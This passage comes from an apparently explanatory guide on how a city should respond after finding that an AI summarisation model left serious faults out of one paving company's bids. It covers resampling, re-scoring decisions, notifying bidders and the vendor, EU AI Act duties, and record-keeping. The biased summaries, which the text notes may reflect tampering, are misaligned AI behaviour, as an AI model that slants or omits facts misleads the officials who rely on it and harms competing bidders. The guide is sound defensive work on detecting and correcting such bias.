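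**Rerunning a sample.** The city has a model from another maker summarise the paving company's 40 bids again, along with 60 bids chosen at random from other tenders. Two people compare the old and new summaries without knowing which model wrote which. Suppose they find that the old summaries left out a serious fault in 18 of the company's 40 bids, but in only three of the other 60. Three in 60 is 5%, and at that rate ordinary omissions would explain only about two of the 18. The low rate in the other bids also suggests that the problem is mostly confined to this company. An organisation with thousands of affected reports could also rerun a sample, starting with the reports behind the most expensive decisions.

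The second model may share the slant, so a person should still read the original files wherever a contract depended on the summary.

**Correcting the decisions.** The city should first review tenders that are still open, then contracts it has awarded but not signed, then contracts already running. People who haven't seen the old summaries should score the bids again. In many cases the same company will win, and the city should record that too. If the result changes after the city has signed a contract, its lawyers will have to say whether it can reopen the decision. Staff should also mark the old summaries as withdrawn and remove them from any archive that a model searches.

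**Telling other people.** The affected bidders need to know which decisions the city is reviewing and when it will finish. The vendor needs the model's version, the prompts and the results so that it can reproduce the problem. It may also be able to confirm what outsiders can only suspect, as Perplexity did when it told Rager and colleagues that it was serving the compressed model. If the model is also on a public hub, the hub needs the model's page address and file hashes, since other organisations may be using it.

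The city should report what it measured and not guess at the motive. The tests show that the model favours the paving company, but the company may know nothing about it. Any evidence that someone tampered with the model is a matter for the police.

Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that have reason to think a high-risk system they use presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A tool that summarises bids would probably not count as high-risk, but the city could adopt the same rules. It should keep its logs for longer than six months, because otherwise it would be deleting the January logs just as the reviewer noticed the problem.

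None of this is possible unless the city has kept the right records from the start:

| Record | Use after a discovery |
|---|---|
| Model version, file hashes, system prompt and settings, with the date of every change | Shows which model wrote each report and when the slant could have begun |
| Source files, prompts and answers | Lets staff find the affected reports and rerun them |
| Who received each report, and what they decided | Shows whom to tell and what to reconsider |
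| Reviewers' judgements from before they read the summary | Shows where the model may have changed the outcome |
| Paired prompts and results from before adoption | Shows whether the slant is new or the first test missed it |

These logs contain every confidential bid, so they need the same protection as the bids. With a hosted service, the vendor may be the only one who knows which version was running on a given day, so the contract must require the vendor to keep that record and hand it over.

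The city can test its records before it needs them by picking a report from five months ago and trying to find the model version, the source files and the decision that followed. If that takes more than an hour, tracing 120 reports would take weeks, and some of the contracts would be under way by then.
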